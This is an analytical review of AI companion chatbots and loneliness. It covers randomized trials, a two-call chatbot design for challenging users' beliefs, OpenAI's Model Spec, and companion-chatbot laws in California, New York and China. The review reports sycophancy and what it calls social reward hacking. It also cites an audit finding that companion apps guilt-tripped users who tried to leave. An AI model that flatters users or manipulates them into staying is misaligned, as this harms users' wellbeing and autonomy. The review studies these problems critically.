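Most of the AI companions studied so far only kept people company. The loneliness trials suggest a different design, in which a chatbot helps people question their beliefs about others and then encourages them to test those beliefs by contacting someone. Researchers have tested parts of this design. A chatbot that taught coping skills reduced loneliness more than a waiting list did in one small trial, and an app that suggests social activities made students slightly less lonely in a larger one. But no published trial appears to have tested prompts to contact people separately from a chatbot's other features, so it isn't known whether the prompts themselves help.

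### A week of CBT from a chatbot

*Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial with 100 Chinese university students. Half used a chatbot called Psy-Bot for seven days, while the other half waited. Each day the app unlocked a 20- to 30-minute lesson on a subject such as settling into a new place or worrying about money. The lessons taught students to question negative thoughts, plan activities and speak up for themselves.

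Loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the waiting group. The difference between the groups' changes was 0.60 standard deviations (interval 0.20 to 1.00). This isn't comparable with the similar average for psychological treatments in the 280-study review, because Wang and colleagues appear to have divided by the spread in how much students' scores changed. Meta-analyses usually divide by the spread of the scores themselves, which is generally wider than the spread of changes over a single week. If scores a week apart correlate at 0.8, for example, an effect of 0.60 shrinks to about 0.38 by the usual method, or a little over 4 points on the 20-to-80 scale.

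The true effect may be even smaller. The chatbot group started 2.5 points lonelier than the waiting group, so its scores had more room to drop. The comparison was also weak because the waiting students got only daily messages thanking them for taking part. Nobody measured loneliness after day seven.

Students who used Psy-Bot also became less depressed (by 0.71 standard deviations), but not less anxious. Their better mood may explain part of the drop in loneliness scores.

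Psy-Bot also has little in common with a companion such as Replika. Psy-Bot's developers wrote about 70% of its replies in advance, and it generated only about 10% freely. The trial is therefore better evidence that an automated CBT course can help lonely students than that an AI friend can.

Other chatbot trials add little evidence. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a meta-analysis of digital treatments for loneliness, includes two trials of conversational robots, with an average effect of −0.08 and an interval from −0.64 to 0.48, so the robots could have helped quite a lot or done some harm. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults* counts 12 studies that reported less loneliness or isolation and eight with mixed or non-significant results, but this count ignores the studies' size and design quality.

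A recent trial shows that researchers can run much stronger tests. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes how 995 distressed students used an AI platform, attended group therapy or waited for 12 weeks. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, the AI group ended up 2.17 points below the therapy group and 2.15 points below the waiting group. Group therapy did no better than waiting on this scale, so the AI platform's advantage over it is not very impressive. ReachMD doesn't list loneliness among the outcomes.

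### Revising beliefs after a breakup

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* is the trial that comes closest to testing whether a chatbot can change a painful belief about a relationship. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) recruited 254 British and American adults who had been through a breakup, on average about 18 months earlier. They assigned 121 to a single conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called *overit*, and the other 133 only filled in questionnaires.

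A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who had talked to the chatbot and by 3.7 points in the comparison group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations because the comparison group had partly caught up. The conversation may therefore mainly have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

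About a third of each group didn't answer the one-week questionnaire, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. Unlike the comparison group, the chatbot group also saw their own distress converted into a "recovery score", which could have influenced their later answers. Most importantly, the comparison group had no conversation, so a chatbot that only listened might have done just as well.

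Menzel and colleagues looked for signs that the chatbot worked by changing people's minds. People who had used the chatbot were 44 percentage points more likely to report a sudden insight, and those who reported one improved more. Insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. However, people who already felt better after the conversation might have been more likely to say it had given them an insight.

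The researchers didn't measure loneliness, and the result may not carry over to it. A breakup is usually in the past, so a new view of it can last without further evidence. But the woman whose colleagues went to lunch without her will see them again tomorrow. If a chatbot persuades her that they probably like her and they then ignore her, she may soon stop believing it.

### Getting a chatbot to disagree

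To help someone revise a belief, a chatbot has to disagree with them at some point. The user may feel dismissed if it disagrees in the first minute, but if it sympathises for half an hour first, it may have endorsed the belief several times before questioning it.

Menzel and colleagues give two reasons ordinary instructions don't solve this. Language models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Training on people's ratings also biases models toward agreement, so a model told to both comfort and challenge the user in the same conversation tends only to comfort them.

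Their solution was to split the work. Each time the user writes something, the software calls a language model twice. One call writes the reply and sees instructions only for the current phase of the conversation. The other reads the last three exchanges and checks whether the conversation has reached five milestones: the user has stated a limiting belief, the chatbot has challenged it, the user has seriously considered another interpretation, the user has expressed a new insight, and the conversation has reached a natural end. There are four phases, which might go like this for the woman with the colleagues:

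| Phase | Instructions to the model | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering context | Understand what happened and listen for limiting beliefs | Ask about the day of the lunch and how she felt |
| Exploring the belief | Identify at least one limiting belief, then explore the evidence for and against it | Ask what makes her think they dislike her, and whether anything suggests otherwise |
| Finding alternatives | Help the user come up with at least one other interpretation, without dismissing the pain | Ask what she would think if they had assumed she was busy |
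| Closing | Help the user say what has changed, then end warmly | Ask whether the lunch looks any different to her now |

Because the model is never given the whole plan at once, it has less opportunity to keep comforting the user and skip the hard part. But the timing is still crude, because the conversation changes phase mostly by counting turns, up to 18. The only firm condition is that the user must state a belief before the second phase can end. Someone who needs ten minutes to describe what happened could face the first challenge too early. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it.

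Menzel and colleagues also didn't compare this design with a single set of instructions, so it isn't clear how much the second call adds. Simpler methods can make a model less agreeable. According to Stanford (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. That might be useful when someone asks for an opinion on a quarrel. But a companion that did this in every reply would also be more critical of a widower who says he misses his wife, even though he has no mistaken belief to correct.

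### When the belief is true

Chatbots that disagree with lonely users' negative thoughts create a new problem, because some of those thoughts are accurate. Psy-Bot's second lesson dealt with campus bullying and taught students to question their thoughts and to be assertive. A bullied student is right to think her classmates are hostile, and a chatbot that looks for kinder explanations of their behaviour could leave her less able to protect herself. She might still benefit from questioning other thoughts, such as that she deserves the bullying or that people will treat her this way wherever she goes.

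The same distinction helps in less extreme cases. "They went without me" is a fact, "they don't like me" is a guess about the reason, and "nobody ever will" is a prediction. A chatbot can accept the fact, treat the guess as uncertain and question the prediction, even if it doesn't know what the colleagues think. Its mistakes will be most harmful when it argues about the guess, because it has only the user's account.

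The design of *overit* does too little to prevent the model from treating a user's accurate belief as a distortion. Exploring the evidence for and against a belief could show that it is true. But the instructions require the model to find at least one limiting belief and at least one alternative, even if the user has no distorted beliefs, and none of the five milestones allows for the conclusion that the user was right.

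It is also hard to tell whether a revised belief is more accurate or merely more comfortable. One participant concluded after the session that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship" and that someone they trusted had let them down. That may be true, but a sycophantic AI would probably have said the same thing, and nobody asked the former partner. A comforting mistake like this may do little damage after a breakup, but a lonely person who learns to blame other people instead of herself could become more suspicious of them.

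Average loneliness scores may hide harm to people who are right that a friend has dropped them. Suppose 100 lonely users each believe this, and 70 are mistaken. A chatbot persuades half of each group to get in touch. Then 35 people find a friend who is glad to hear from them, and 15 are turned away after the chatbot raised their hopes. Average loneliness might well fall, even though those 15 people now have stronger evidence that nobody wants them. The real share of lonely people who are right is unknown. A trial could estimate it by recruiting pairs of friends who have lost touch and privately asking each person whether they would like to hear from the other.

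### An app that suggests seeing people

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of a chatbot that encourages human contact. The trial tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and recommends an activity. Some activities are solitary, such as keeping a journal or going for a walk, while others involve people, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. Sunnie may also suggest ways to resolve a conflict when users have one with someone.

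The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use Flourish for six weeks or to wait for access. They asked the first group to open it at least twice a week. The main social results were:

| Measure | Group | At the start | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (3–9) | Flourish | 5.58 | 5.10 |
| | Waiting list | 5.60 | 5.40 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | Flourish | 5.64 | 6.11 |
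| | Waiting list | 5.61 | 5.68 |

After six weeks, students with the app were 0.30 points less lonely, or about 0.18 standard deviations. In the main statistical model, which also uses answers from people who later dropped out, loneliness fell by only about 0.15 points more in the app group. The gain in belonging was also modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Both results were barely statistically significant, and Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, so one or two of the positive results could be due to chance.

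These small effects are still interesting because students typically used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. Three weeks of daily chats with Replika produced no detectable reduction in loneliness compared with word games, although that trial was smaller and had a stricter comparison. Students in the waiting group knew they were missing out on an app meant to make them feel better, which alone could explain an effect as large as the one Cachia and colleagues found. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it. The researchers who collected the data at the three colleges had no such interests.

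Cachia and colleagues suspect that suggestions to connect with people contributed to the benefit. The increase in belonging fits that idea, since talking only to Sunnie seems less likely to make students feel more a part of their campus. But everyone with the app also received mindfulness exercises, badges, weekly reports and its other features, and the researchers did not measure how often students saw other people. To isolate the effect of the suggestions, they would have to compare the full app with a version that recommends only solitary activities.

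### Do people act on an AI's advice?

Prompts to call a friend can help only if people follow them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow AI advice in a study of 2,302 British adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model widely used at the time, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about their hobbies.

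Two to three weeks after talking with GPT-4o, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had. GPT-4o also offered suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed them.

Yet by the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem were not detectably better or worse off than those who had chatted about hobbies (estimate −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, their well-being was slightly worse than the hobby group's, by about 0.09 standard deviations, perhaps because they had been thinking about something unpleasant. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated to improve their lives.

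People can follow a chatbot's advice and be no better off, which is a reason to doubt that prompts will cure loneliness. But it isn't strong evidence that they would fail. Luettgau and colleagues measured general well-being after one conversation, most participants had not come for help with loneliness, and much of the advice had nothing to do with other people. A companion could also follow up a week later and ask how a suggested phone call went, as the coaches did in the behavioural activation trials.

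The high rates of following advice may also be misleading because they are self-reported. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but the AI group's donations did not differ from those of the other groups. Donating money is not much like calling a friend, but the result is a good reason to count actual calls and visits when testing prompts.

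Making advice more actionable may not make people much more likely to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues told some versions of the AI to give actionable advice and others to give general advice, and found no reliable difference in how many people followed it. Giving the AI personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A companion that knows about a user's old friend Marta might therefore do slightly better by suggesting a call to her than by recommending more social contact, though a user who expects rejection may still not call.

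### Rehearsing a conversation

Practice with an AI might make that call easier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of American teenagers in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. It also describes the evidence that companions help people in the rest of their lives as the most tentative it reviews.

*VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2025) is the closest study of rehearsal for anxious people. Its system has users talk to several AI characters, in imitation of exposure therapy, in which people face a feared situation in gradual steps. After six days, users reported less social anxiety, isolation and avoidance of people. But the study had only ten users and no comparison group, so it mainly shows that the idea is workable.

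Larger experiments have tested whether practice improves conversation skills. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people had four-minute text conversations with AI characters who had lost a job or a relative, and some then received feedback from an AI coach. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which 94 novice counsellors practised on simulated patients with or without feedback. The counsellors' empathy declined with practice alone, but feedback prevented this decline.

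That decline is a reason to doubt that rehearsal automatically helps. People who practise without feedback may repeat their mistakes, and a simulated friend who responds warmly to a clumsy apology could teach a user to make clumsy apologies. The result may not apply to lonely people, though, because counsellors are learning to help strangers, while a lonely person usually wants to make or keep a friend. None of these experiments followed people into a real conversation with someone they knew, so none tested whether rehearsal helps there.

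### Repairing friendships and making introductions

Trials of AI help with a damaged relationship have mostly not measured the relationship itself. The topics in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships, but its main questions were about how people related to the AI, not whether they made up with a friend.

A chatbot can also talk to both people at once. *Remini* (2025) tested a chatbot that guides loved ones through shared memories. Among 48 participants, those who used it were in a better mood, more emotionally in tune and more open with each other than those who used a simpler version. Relationship quality improved with both versions, so much of the benefit may have come from setting aside time to reminisce together. If so, a chatbot could still be useful by giving two people a reason to do it. However, the participants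 already had someone willing to join them, and a lonely user may not.

For people without anyone to call, introductions would be more useful than prompts. A companion with thousands of users could in principle ask two lonely people in the same town whether they would like to meet. No trial appears to have tested this. The closest evidence is the UBC trial, in which researchers paired new students with each other. It suggests that an introduction can work when both people have agreed to it and have something in common. A commercial service would also have to verify users' identities, and lonely people may be attractive targets for fraud.

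*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how relationships with AI should end, recommends that companions lead users back to human relationships by reminding them of past social successes, encouraging them to reconnect with people they know and offering concrete ways to do it. The paper presents these as design principles and doesn't test whether they reduce loneliness.

A larger trial of Flourish should provide some evidence on the effect of adding a human partner. Tundra Space's *A Multi-Institutional Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Trial of Student Well-Being* describes assigning students to a waiting list, to the app alone or to the app with a "Flourish Buddy". *Study of Student Flourishing* lists a planned enrollment of 2,500 students, a planned completion date of April 2026 and the app's maker as sponsor. If students with a buddy become less lonely than those who use the app alone,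 the partner is the most likely reason, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot could have found them one.

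## What developers and laws now require of companion AI

Developers have to decide how their AI should answer lonely people before anyone has run trials to show what works best, and several governments now regulate those answers. OpenAI asks its models to offer some company, encourage human relationships and limit closeness. Legislators have instead relied mainly on crisis referrals and reminders that the companion isn't human. Crisis referrals address a serious danger, but there is little reason to expect the reminders to make anyone less lonely.

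### OpenAI's rule on real-world ties

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec, its published instructions for how its models should behave. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should support users' connection to the wider world even if they see the model as a companion. It must avoid any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

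People can lose the desire for company without losing the capacity for it, or vice versa. A user who has already talked everything over with an AI may no longer want to ring a friend, as the dulled-motive prediction holds. Another may want company as much as ever but have grown more suspicious of people. Counting how often users see their friends would not distinguish these two cases.

In one of the worked examples OpenAI gives for this rule, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. The approved reply sympathises, offers to talk and asks what would help most, without mentioning friends. The rejected reply tells the user how special they are and says the assistant wishes it could hold them. OpenAI is therefore asking for company without intimacy when loneliness is passing. That seems sensible, since a person who wants a chat may not want advice.

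In another example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because the friends never understand. The approved reply suggests that friends who don't understand at first may still care, then asks whether the user has considered telling them how they feel or talking to someone else they trust. The reply offers a different interpretation and a way to test it, much as a CBT therapist might. But it offers the interpretation before asking what the friends did. If they have been cruel, the user may feel that the AI is siding with the friends.

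In a third example, a user is developing romantic feelings for the AI. The approved reply accepts the feelings as long as they don't affect real-life relationships or lead to withdrawal. This leaves the user to judge how the feelings affect their relationships, which the three-week Replika trial suggests people do badly.

OpenAI also forbids its models to "proactively escalate emotional closeness", which covers an AI that flirts first. It forbids "undue" familiarity too, but what counts as undue is open to interpretation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company made one model's default personality more conversational in January 2026, and users can adjust ChatGPT's warmth. In the experiments with a steering vector, people became most attached to a moderately friendly AI, so a model could match every approved example and still be close to the manner that produces the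 most attachment. In March, OpenAI reduced its use of teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which are another way of keeping people talking.

### The 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

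In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI comes close to addressing whether a companion should satisfy its user or steer them. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may instead raise something the user has overlooked or might later regret, then leave the decision to them.

This would allow the AI to ask the woman whose colleagues went to lunch without her what other reasons they might have had, and to offer help with an invitation. If she said she only wanted to complain about her day, the AI should let her. It would be harder to justify the AI repeatedly bringing up the invitation because it had concluded that she needed friends.

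### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its models did not yet fully reflect it. The company has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for new models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI defines such reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT should respond to signs of it by encouraging users to turn to other people and professional help.

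OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This is a substantial improvement by OpenAI's own standard, but that standard assesses the model's replies, and a user could receive only satisfactory replies and remain just as lonely.

Changing how a companion behaves can also hurt people who are already attached to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion's personality was updated. A developer who suddenly makes a warm companion more distant to reduce dependence may upset the most dependent users most.

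### Anthropic and Replika

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", but the company studies these uses because people turn to Claude for them. It wants to avoid AI that exploits users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue at the expense of their well-being. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, which includes being exceptionally helpful while also being honest. An honest model could comfort the woman without assuring her that her colleagues must like her, which it cannot know.

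Replika starts from the opposite purpose, which is to provide company. It has long advertised a companion that cares, is always there to listen and is always on the user's side. A good friend can be on someone's side and still doubt that their colleagues meant any harm. But if the developer trains the companion on users' ratings, it could easily learn to show loyalty by agreeing with users.

### The laws in California, New York and China

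California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports. Companies must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to tell everyone. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the California Legislature's *SB243* also requires a notice at least every three hours of continued use, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

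New York's law has been in force since November 2025. As enacted, it requires companies to tell users of all ages that the companion isn't human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Companies must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

China's interim rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes reminders after two hours of continuous use, pop-ups when a user shows signs of dependency and intervention in cases of extreme distress. Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists banned conduct, including pleasing users excessively, inducing emotional dependence and damaging users' real relationships. Companies also may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

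| Duty | California, as enacted | New York, as enacted | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users it is AI | If they could be misled, and always for known minors | All users, repeated every three hours | All users, repeated at signs of dependency |
| Suggest a break | Known minors, every three hours | No | After two hours of continuous use |
| Respond to a crisis | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services | Intervene in extreme distress |
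| Avoid fostering dependence | No general ban | No general ban | Banned |

California legislators considered rules closer to China's. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have required companies to take reasonable steps against encouraging more use and to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The enacted law left out both duties. Unlike a notice every three hours, they would have governed how a companion behaves throughout a conversation.

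Guo reports that the Chinese rules encourage companies to develop AI companionship for older people and support for people with special needs. The rules are stricter for minors, banning AI romantic partners and virtual relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

The rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for work, education and customer service. They are less clear about general assistants that people use for work but also confide in regularly.

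### Reminders that the companion isn't human

Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, thinks systems should remind users who confuse virtual and real relationships that "This is a machine, not a real person". The reminder would help those users, but it would mostly tell people like the trial participants what they already know. Participants generally knew they were talking to an AI, and many became attached to it anyway.

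No published trial appears to have tested whether these reminders help or harm lonely users, and either is plausible. If chats comfort people mainly by making them feel heard, a reminder that no person is listening could reduce that comfort just when a user has described something painful. It could also prompt the user to call a friend or relative. The effect probably depends on whether the user has someone to call.

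A trial could randomly assign adult users of companion apps to see no reminders, reminders that the companion isn't human, or reminders that name a person they had said they would like to see more often. After a month, the researchers would compare the groups' loneliness and their numbers of calls and visits. Only the reminder that names a person directs users to human contact, and no law in the table requires it.

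### Reminders to take a break

A break reminder can help a lonely person only by freeing time that they then spend better. It doesn't change how they interpret other people or give them anyone to talk to.

Many users would never reach a limit of two or three hours. Average use in *Self-Expansion Through AI* works out to about 47 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every night would spend 365 hours with it in a year without reaching the limit. A person who plays a long fantasy game with a chatbot one Sunday would reach it that afternoon, though the game may have no effect on their friendships.

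Short conversations may matter more than long ones. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) begins with Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old who lost her temper after someone bumped into her on the subway, but "did not call a friend or message her boyfriend". If someone in her position complains to a chatbot for five minutes instead, they miss a small chance for human contact, and the conversation is too short for any time limit to apply.

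Giving up AI for two weeks reduced ChatGPT users' loneliness by only about one point on the 20-to-80 scale, and a user can close a reminder and keep typing. If a reminder cut use by a tenth and the benefit shrank in proportion, loneliness would fall by about a tenth of a point. The effect may not be proportional, but a reminder is unlikely to reduce loneliness more than two weeks without AI did.

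Reminders to take a break may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as getting a teenager to bed. According to Xinhua, more than 20% of the minors in a large Chinese survey said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. That is worrying, but a child with no one to talk to at school could also say this, and a reminder to take a break wouldn't solve that child's problem.

### Crisis referral

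Crisis referral is meant to direct people in danger to a trained person, so it would be unfair to judge it by loneliness scores. Some of the chats that Character.AI users shared with researchers involved suicidal thoughts. Companion AI will be used by people in danger, and referring them is a reasonable minimum.

How well these referrals work depends on detection. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough. Anthropic already uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios on these subjects, according to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, so some people who see the referral will be writing a story.

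From July 2027, Californian companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*. A higher number could mean better detection, more users in distress or more false alarms. The number also doesn't show whether anyone called a helpline. Companies could learn more by asking willing users a few days later whether they contacted someone and whether it helped.

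### Bans on fostering dependence

China's ban on pleasing users excessively has more experimental support than any of the reminders, because trials of sycophantic AI found some social harm. Regulators could also check compliance without following users for months, by reusing the test by Cheng and colleagues and counting how often a companion sides with people most readers think are in the wrong.

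The ban on damaging real relationships is harder to enforce. An inspector reading one lonely user's chats couldn't tell whether the user lost friends because of the companion or started using it after losing them. A company could run a large randomized trial to find out whether its companion reduces human contact on average, but a ban alone doesn't require it to.

Detecting dependence is also difficult. A system that looked for the dependency pattern described by Kirk and colleagues would interrupt about a quarter of a friendly AI's users, most of whom would probably have shown the same pattern with a colder version. The interruption would be modest. According to Hong Kong China News Agency, companies must respond to signs of over-dependence with a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. Most users don't need this kind of reminder.

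The rules may still produce useful evidence. Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI services, recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. If those features included characters that people talked to for company, many attached users lost a companion at the same time, whether or not they were ready. As with a long outage, studying them could show whether they turned to friends or just became lonelier.

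## The case for satisfying users and the case for steering them

Within the limits set by law and company rules, developers have to decide what a companion is for. They can aim to satisfy users by giving them the company and comfort they ask for and rate highly, or to steer them toward building relationships with other people. Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has argued for parts of both approaches. Loneliness research gives more support to helping users examine and test what they expect of other people than to steering, though it is sometimes taken to favour steering.

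### Giving people the company they ask for

Adults can spend their evenings gardening or watching television without having to show that it improves their friendships. A man who has dealt with customers all day and wants to discuss football with a chatbot may know what he needs better than a developer who has never met him. Overriding his choice for his own benefit would be paternalism, which needs a good justification.

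This objection is convincing against a companion that refuses to chat or keeps bringing up friends he doesn't want to discuss, but much less so against a single suggestion he can ignore. It also leaves open what the default should be, and developers can't avoid having one. A model trained on people's ratings already tends to agree with its users, though no user chose that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building people's confidence, but considers the effect of AI companions more ambiguous.

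Relief also matters in itself, even when the cause of the loneliness still needs attention. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul". Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, says that chatting with a bot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

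A large French trial suggests that chatbot conversations people enjoy might still make them lonelier. Osmonbekov reports that researchers followed 12,365 adults for 28 days. Half were asked to have personal conversations with AI chatbots, and the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Unlike most earlier trials, this one had a comparison group with no assigned AI conversations and enough people to detect a small effect.

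The harm may well be small. A trial of this size could detect a difference as small as about 0.05 standard deviations, or half a point on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale. The participants had also been assigned to chat, so some may have given up a dinner with friends for a conversation they didn't particularly want. Someone who seeks out a companion because they have no plans for the evening has less to give up. Still, the trial makes it harder to assume that relief comes without harm.

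### People with no ready alternative

In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, even if she kept repeating herself. Bloom thinks loneliness is meant to prompt action, but that some people can't act on it and so suffer for nothing. There also isn't enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener every day. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that AI could spare human carers some exhausting work, leaving them more energy for when they are most needed.

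The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects that a chatbot's empathy is only a pretence, according to The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*. This is a good reason not to replace a willing visitor with a chatbot, but a weaker reason to withhold one from someone who has no visitors.

But fewer people may be in this position than it seems. In Choi and colleagues' trial of homebound people, those who planned activities with a coach became less lonely than those who received friendly video visits. A bereaved man may have neighbours, and someone rejected by one friend may have others. There is good reason to comfort people immediately when they are housebound, bereaved or rejected, but their situation doesn't show that nothing else would help.

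Some users may also experience redirection as another rejection. A woman who says she feels lonely and is told to call a friend might conclude that even the chatbot wants to be rid of her. Direct evidence is lacking, but the loop theory suggests that people who already expect rejection would be the most likely to react this way. Users can become attached enough for a companion's behaviour to hurt them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

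A companion can reduce the risk by listening first and staying in the conversation after it makes a suggestion. The objection is therefore mainly about how and when to steer, not whether to.

### Preferences that change with use

The argument from autonomy assumes that users' choices are their own. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long relationship with an AI can change what a person wants. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean making AI serve people's goals while taking account of how the relationship shapes those goals. If someone starts using a companion to practise conversation and a year later wants to talk only to the companion, their continued use is poor evidence that the companion has served them well.

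They compare the danger to reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend. A cleaning robot, for example, might knock over vases so that it has more to clean up. In what they call social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being, which can happen without anyone intending it.

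Some trial results fit this account. British adults who discussed personal matters with an AI for a month became more interested in AI companionship than those who debated policy with one, but showed no detectable gain in social health. But human friends also change what people want. Someone who joins a climbing club for the exercise and stays for the company has not been manipulated. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

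One test they suggest is whether users would endorse the change on reflection if they knew how it had come about. The climber probably would, but a man who realised that he had stopped calling his brother because the AI never argued with him might not. However, a developer could apply this test without asking the user, and a company that decides what a lonely man would want "on reflection" can justify almost any interference. The test respects his autonomy only if he does the reflecting himself.

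### Engagement and profit

Companies that sell AI companions typically earn money from engagement. The same paper on attachment describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which emotionally manipulated users who tried to leave. One message was "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a sample of the general population, such messages increased engagement. De Freitas, who wrote the paper, thinks the messages exploit people's desire to care for others, because leaving feels like abandoning someone in distress.

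This weakens the argument that companies that maximise engagement are simply giving people what they want. A user who stays another ten minutes out of guilt improves the company's engagement figures without getting anything he came for. Some developers are open about the appeal of a companion that never criticises. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

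Profit alone isn't evidence of harm, since therapists and dance schools also earn money from lonely people. Incentives also depend on pricing. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription earns no more from a user who chats for ten hours than from one who chats for one, though it still loses money when a user makes friends and cancels. A developer who sells a companion that promises better friendships also has an incentive to claim success without measuring it. It is sensible to distrust both kinds of company until they have tested what their products do.

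### Loneliness as a prompt

Bloom defends AI company for people who can't act on their loneliness, but he worries about everyone else. He compares loneliness to boredom, which pushes people to find something worth doing unless a phone game relieves it first. Loneliness can push someone to text a friend or to ask what they might be doing to drive people away. A teenager whose AI companion always seems captivated by his monologues may never learn to notice when people are bored.

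The French trial provides some support, since people who chatted with AI spent less time with friends and family. But Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, says some conversations may instead have prolonged users' grievances or brooding and left them less inclined to go out. If relief is the problem, a companion that was better at comforting people would do more damage, but if brooding is, one that helped people stop might do some good.

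Bloom's argument also assumes that lonely people learn the right lesson from the discomfort. According to the loop theory, many instead conclude that others are hostile, and withdraw. A widower may have made no social mistake to correct. So the argument applies best to people who have recently become lonely and have others within reach, and it gives little reason to withhold comfort from someone who has been lonely for 20 years.

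### What people offer besides comfort

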